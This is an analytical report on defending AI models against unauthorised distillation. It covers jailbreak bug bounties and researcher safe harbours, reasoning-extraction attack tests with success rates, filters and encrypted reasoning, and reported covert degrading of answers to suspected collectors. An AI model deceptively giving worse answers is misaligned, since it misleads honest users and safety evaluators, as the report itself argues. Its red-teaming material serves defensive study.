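Outside researchers can't properly test an AI company's safeguards without trying to defeat them, which the terms of service normally forbid. Companies partly address this by inviting people to attack their systems. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Participants had permission to attack only that system, and only for that purpose. They found no such jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but one report exposed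 a fault in the surrounding software that had let some text through after the filter flagged it.

Other programmes give approved researchers free or cheaper access to commercial models, but they don't necessarily permit jailbreaking and rarely include a helpful-only model.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that programmes in which a company chooses who takes part can't replace independent access. The company may favour people it already knows or expects to be friendly, and students and researchers at small institutions are less likely to get in. They proposed that companies commit to two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting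 universities or another independent body vouch for researchers, or by giving them a fair appeal.

Who gets to test seems to matter. In the bounty for an intermediate version of Anthropic's newer filters, no participant found a jailbreak that drew nearly full detail on every question. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group of testers can therefore miss jailbreaks that another would find, though this doesn't show that Anthropic excluded anyone unfairly.

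A provider has reason to be cautious about broad protection for researchers, because a distillation campaign and a large safety study can look alike in its logs. Both may involve thousands of attempts to get past a content control, and someone collecting training data could claim to be a researcher. Limiting volume and banning training on the results would make a safe harbour harder to abuse, while still letting people report a flaw, which takes only a few examples.

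However, they would rule out the experiment proposed earlier, which compares training on jailbroken answers with training on answers from a helpful-only model. That experiment requires thousands of harmful answers, permission to train on them and a model that companies seldom share. For now, only developers and the few outside groups they trust with such a model can run it.

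## Tests of defences and their costs

Providers can act against unauthorised collection at several points, starting when someone opens an account. A collector blocked at that stage gets no data. Later defences let the collector use the model but withhold or spoil part of the data. All these defences also affect some customers who have no interest in distillation.

### Accounts and coordinated traffic

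Identity checks stop a collector from getting the accounts needed to send requests in bulk. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it describes as common weak points. Much of the burden would therefore fall on students, independent researchers and small companies, some of whom Longpre and colleagues want providers to protect.

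Providers can also watch how customers use their accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to look for usage out of proportion to the subscription and for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. An honest startup whose product suddenly becomes popular might show similar usage patterns.

Accounts that look normal individually may still be working together. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a mathematician asking for the steps of a proof and a collector seeking the same proof as training data send the same request. Providers can learn more from a set of related requests. Javaheri and colleagues judged from the public reports that providers were mostly recognising campaigns in hindsight.

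Anthropic says it has become faster at stopping these campaigns. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French account of the measures Anthropic described in October 2026, reports that the company now links signals from many accounts and has banned some networks less than two hours after a campaign began. According to Tom's Hardware, the campaign OpenAI disclosed in September began on 1 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July.

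Even two hours can be enough for a large operation to collect useful training data. The traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 68,000 exchanges an hour. At 35 exchanges per rollout, that would give about 3,900 rollouts in two hours, and Shen and colleagues' student model improved by 9 percentage points after only 400 rollouts. But a new campaign would probably start more slowly than that average, and early detection keeps it from growing.

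Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands. These numbers are a poor measure of success, because a provider could report the same number of bans whether it caught nearly every collector or missed most of them.

### Filters and restrictions on reasoning

Most of the new defences protect models' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum counts collecting it among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. OpenAI has trained its newest models to recognise and refuse requests for protected reasoning, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Classifiers also scan the requests and answers. In September OpenAI added checks that run while the model is generating an answer and hold back text that might expose reasoning. Anthropic uses a pair of classifiers and had internal and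 external teams attack them to find weaknesses it could fix.

These filters deny a collector readable reasoning but not the ordinary answers, summaries and tool calls that every customer receives.

Both companies have also limited where encrypted reasoning works. In OpenAI's service, the customer's software keeps an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning and returns it with the next request so the model can continue from it. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, tie that copy to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the encrypted reasoning.

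Anthropic has similar restrictions. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, developer accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain parts of an earlier conversation, and older Claude models can't read the newer models' reasoning. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that sent the original request can use the reasoning, so a company that buys someone else's transcripts gets encrypted text it can't use.

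### OpenAI's evaluation

On 20 November OpenAI published a test of these defences. Six AI models tried to recover protected reasoning, adapting their attempts to how the system responded. The test was black-box, meaning the models could see only what a customer sees. OpenAI pooled their results.

The last two columns of the table show how many pieces of reasoning a collector would get from 16,000 attempts, the number OpenAI counted in July, if each success yielded one. These figures are simple arithmetic and not part of OpenAI's results.

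| Reasoning sought | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Yield of 16,000 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 8,640 | 32 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 3,664 | 144 |

Attack success fell by a factor of about 270 for earlier reasoning and about 25 for current reasoning. The restrictions on encrypted copies may explain part of the difference. They can keep earlier reasoning from reaching the model under the wrong conditions, but the model needs its current reasoning to write the answer. Protecting current reasoning depends more on training and classifiers, which sometimes fail.

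The improvement is large enough that it must reflect a real change, at least against attacks of this kind. It is less certain how well the defences would do against a determined laboratory, because the average success rate can be low even when one method works reliably. If five of the six attackers had failed completely and all six had made the same number of attempts, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2 percent of the time. A collector can build a whole campaign on one method that works, as Anthropic says one laboratory did.

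Neither IT之家 nor Asianet Newsable gives the number of attempts, which also affects how precise the 0.2 percent figure is. If it came from two successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent. An estimate based on 100,000 attempts would be much more precise.

The test also changed the model and the safeguards together, so GPT-6.2 Astra might have resisted better than GPT-6 Astra even under the old safeguards. OKDiario reports that OpenAI is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could separate the two effects by repeating the test on that model. The published percentages cover only Astra, although OpenAI also strengthened Sol.

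OpenAI chose the attackers, ran the test and reported the result itself. Outsiders have provided one limited check. The attacks that researchers reported to the companies in the summer stopped working, but new ones might still succeed.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that collectors harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* expresses this estimate as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

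| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Share of test attacks that recovered reasoning | Reasoning tokens that collectors extracted |
| Where | An internal test | Its own platform |
| Reported reduction | 99.6% for earlier reasoning, 96.1% for current reasoning | About 90 to 99% |

Anthropic's number has the advantage of coming from real collectors, who choose their own methods and have much to gain, but it includes only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. If some collectors have become harder to spot, the number falls even though they are still getting data. OpenAI's test doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI knows about every attack it launched.

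The estimate, a 90 to 99 percent reduction, is also wide and recent. Ten times as much still gets out at 90 percent as at 99 percent. The restrictions on new accounts had begun at most six weeks earlier, and according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

The effect of such a reduction on a student model depends on the size of the campaign. On the rough curve from Shen and colleagues' coding experiment, cutting 16,000 rollouts to 1,600 would lower the student's score from 46.6 to about 38 percent, still well above its starting score of 24.4 percent. Cutting them to 160 would leave fewer than the 400 rollouts that produced the first 9 points of improvement. But if Alibaba's alleged campaign came to 4.3 million rollouts, 1 percent would be 43,000, more than twice the largest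 dataset in that experiment. Anthropic's estimate concerns reasoning, so a collector might lose 99 percent of the reasoning and still keep all the answers.

### Testing the student after further training

Both companies measured what leaves their systems, but the purpose of a defence is to make the student less capable. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective just after distillation fail once the student has had further reinforcement learning (RL). Their RL experiments covered only mathematics and used students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a leading laboratory's model or for long coding tasks. It still casts doubt on any evaluation that stops after supervised fine-tuning, because serious developers normally continue with RL.

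A better evaluation would train three copies of the same student. One learns from the teacher's unprotected outputs, one from the outputs with the defence in place, and one gets no teacher data. All three then go through the same RL. If U, D and N are their final scores, in that order, the share of the teacher's contribution that the defence removes is

(U − D) / (U − N).

In an invented example, the scores after SFT are 40, 25 and 20, so the defence seems to have removed 75 percent of the benefit. After RL the scores are 55, 53 and 45, and the same formula gives 20 percent. Measuring only after SFT would therefore make the defence look almost four times as effective as it is after RL.

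The test needs a copy trained without teacher data because RL improves all three copies. Without that copy, a tester couldn't tell whether the defence had failed or the teacher's outputs no longer mattered. After RL, OpenAI's own student trained with exact reasoning kept its lead only at the largest test-time budget, so hiding reasoning may protect less capability than the fall in extraction suggests.

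A tester should also measure how the defence affects the teacher. Antidistillation methods alter a teacher's outputs so that students learn less from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the best earlier methods also made the teacher significantly worse, which made them impractical. Javaheri and colleagues think a company would probably not accept even a 10 percent relative loss in the teacher's performance.

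### The cost to honest customers

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction filter below 0.1 percent. If this means that the filter wrongly stops fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, it's a good rate for a single question but less comfortable for an agent. At exactly 0.1 percent, with errors spread at random, an agent that makes 35 requests would have a

1 − 0.999³⁵ ≈ 3.4%

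chance of meeting at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on customers whose requests resemble extraction, such as teachers who want a model to explain its thinking in detail.

Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones when extraction attempts are rare. If a million requests include 1,000 extraction attempts, a filter that catches 99 percent of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent blocks 990 attempts and 999 legitimate requests. If there were only 100 attempts, it would block about ten legitimate requests for every malicious one.

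Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks before Claude answers. KultureGeek says the charge applies where Anthropic estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1 percent. If a collector pays c for every attempt, including failures, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, that is 500 times the price of an attempt. A success would cost much less if failures were free. But honest customers whom the filter blocks by mistake also pay without getting an answer, which Anthropic could avoid by refunding charges after a successful appeal.

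Clubic reports that the restrictions on reasoning forced several developers to change their software. Applications often shorten or edit earlier conversations to save money, but with OpenAI's new models this can make the service discard reasoning the model would have used.

Anthropic also bears some of the cost, and says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Giving up this income makes it more credible that the company takes distillation seriously, but doesn't show that the defences work.

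The drawbacks of hiding a model's reasoning are harder to measure. A customer who wants to know why a model made a mistake sees only a summary, which may leave out the step where it went wrong. Outside auditors have the same problem when they look for signs that a model recognised a test or considered deceiving someone. A provider could let auditors read the original reasoning under an agreement, much as government testers have worked with filters switched off, but independent researchers without an agreement would still depend on the summary. Summaries do benefit ordinary users. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries keep models from revealing sensitive information in their reasoning, such as memorised passwords.

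### Answers altered in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to go beyond blocking and "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that the collector gains less from them. A provider might remove useful detail from an answer or introduce errors. The collector loses good training data, cannot trust the rest, and may spend a lot of money training on the altered answers before noticing.

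Altering answers is attractive because, unlike blocking a request, it doesn't reveal to the collector that the provider has recognised the request. But the agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. Ordinary customers have no reason to check, so those whom the provider mistakes for collectors may be the most easily fooled.

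For honest users who are wrongly flagged, an altered answer is worse than a block. They can respond to a block by rephrasing the request, complaining or going to a competitor, but if they receive slightly wrong code, they may put it into a product. At the 0.1 percent false-positive rate used above, a million honest requests would produce 1,000 altered answers. The provider would also have trouble discovering these mistakes, because customers don't appeal a decision they don't know about.

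Safety testing could suffer too, because an evaluator may send thousands of similar requests, which can look like distillation. If the provider secretly made the model's answers worse, the evaluator would underestimate what the model can do, which would be dangerous in a subject such as cybersecurity. A provider could exempt known evaluators, but this would again favour researchers it has chosen.

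Providers can also alter their outputs by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that they hope a student model trained on those outputs will reproduce. A provider could then test a rival's released model for the pattern. Finding it would help show that the rival trained on the outputs it collected, which is the claim that server logs support least. *Trace Rewriting* warns that most existing watermarks for this purpose raise too many false alarms, so an accused company can plausibly deny the charge. It proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that it is less useful to a student and also leaves a detectable mark.

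#### What Anthropic has acknowledged

Techzine reports that Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation, which would make it an example of what the agencies recommend. Anthropic has been open about part of this, the existence of a safeguard. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the company's launch post for Fable 5 named distillation as one of three areas with new safeguards, along with cybersecurity and biology and chemistry.

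Whether a customer learns that it has acted on a particular request is a separate question. AI News' coverage of the February disclosure describes safeguards that make outputs less effective for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. That wording could cover altered answers as well as summaries, as could the word "degraded" in Anthropic's account of Zhipu's campaign.

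The October measures are easier to classify because a customer would notice most of them. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists limits on the movement of reasoning, classifiers that block extraction, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. This list neither confirms nor rules out Techzine's account of covertly unhelpful answers. Anthropic could settle the question by saying whether Claude ever gives a deliberately worse answer without telling the customer, and by publishing how often this happens to legitimate users. It could do both without revealing how it detects collectors.

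### Sharing information between companies

Sharing indicators, such as details of the accounts and networks involved in a campaign, stops collectors from looking like new customers at every provider. OpenAI exchanges indicators with other model developers and gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners. The agencies want cloud platforms and services that resell access to many models to take part too, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

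Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes the cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a move from an open environment towards firmer boundaries. This cooperation could make a mistake more serious for the customer. If one company wrongly bans a researcher, they can use another company's model, unless all the companies act on the same indicator.

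The case for sharing is that a defence at one company may send collectors to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's new defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. The sources alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK published the article, and Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. No one has released technical evidence for the claim.

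It is plausible that the collectors replaced some of Claude's reasoning with GPT-6 Astra's, since OpenAI found in its own test that Astra's original safeguards were easy to defeat. If they did, Anthropic's figure of a 90 to 99 percent fall overstates how much they lost. A company can measure the fall on its own platform, but only several companies working together could tell whether the total fell.

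### Laws and sanctions

Without new laws, a provider's main legal complaint is breach of contract. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the campaigns they detected to be violations of their terms of service. A breach gives a provider grounds to close an account, but a contract claim may be of little use against a foreign laboratory that worked through intermediaries.

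American policymakers have proposed stronger measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign actors who systematically extract data from American models. Committee approval is an early stage, and the bill would still have to pass both chambers of Congress. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, has also issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, calling foreign campaigns of adversarial distillation a national security threat.

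Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that Trump administration officials threatened Chinese companies with sanctions in July. Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepted that the public had reason to care but said that "ultimately, there is a technical question" to solve. OpenAI's 54 percent figure, published four months later, suggests that much of that work remained at the time.

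Sanctions could reach a laboratory that no provider can sue effectively, and could make its whole operation more expensive, whereas a ban removes only some accounts. They would also make it far more damaging to blame the wrong laboratory, and companies and agencies have so far published little evidence that outsiders could check. To persuade other countries that its sanctions were justified, a government would probably have to show more of its evidence, even if this revealed something about how providers detect collectors.

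The Center for Data Innovation supports a strong legal framework but warns that a badly designed law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, in which researchers send a model thousands of questions and record the answers. A law that defined the offence by the volume of automated requests would cover these researchers. Defining it instead by deception and the training of a rival model would exclude most of them, but the law would be harder to enforce because a provider seldom sees how its outputs are used.
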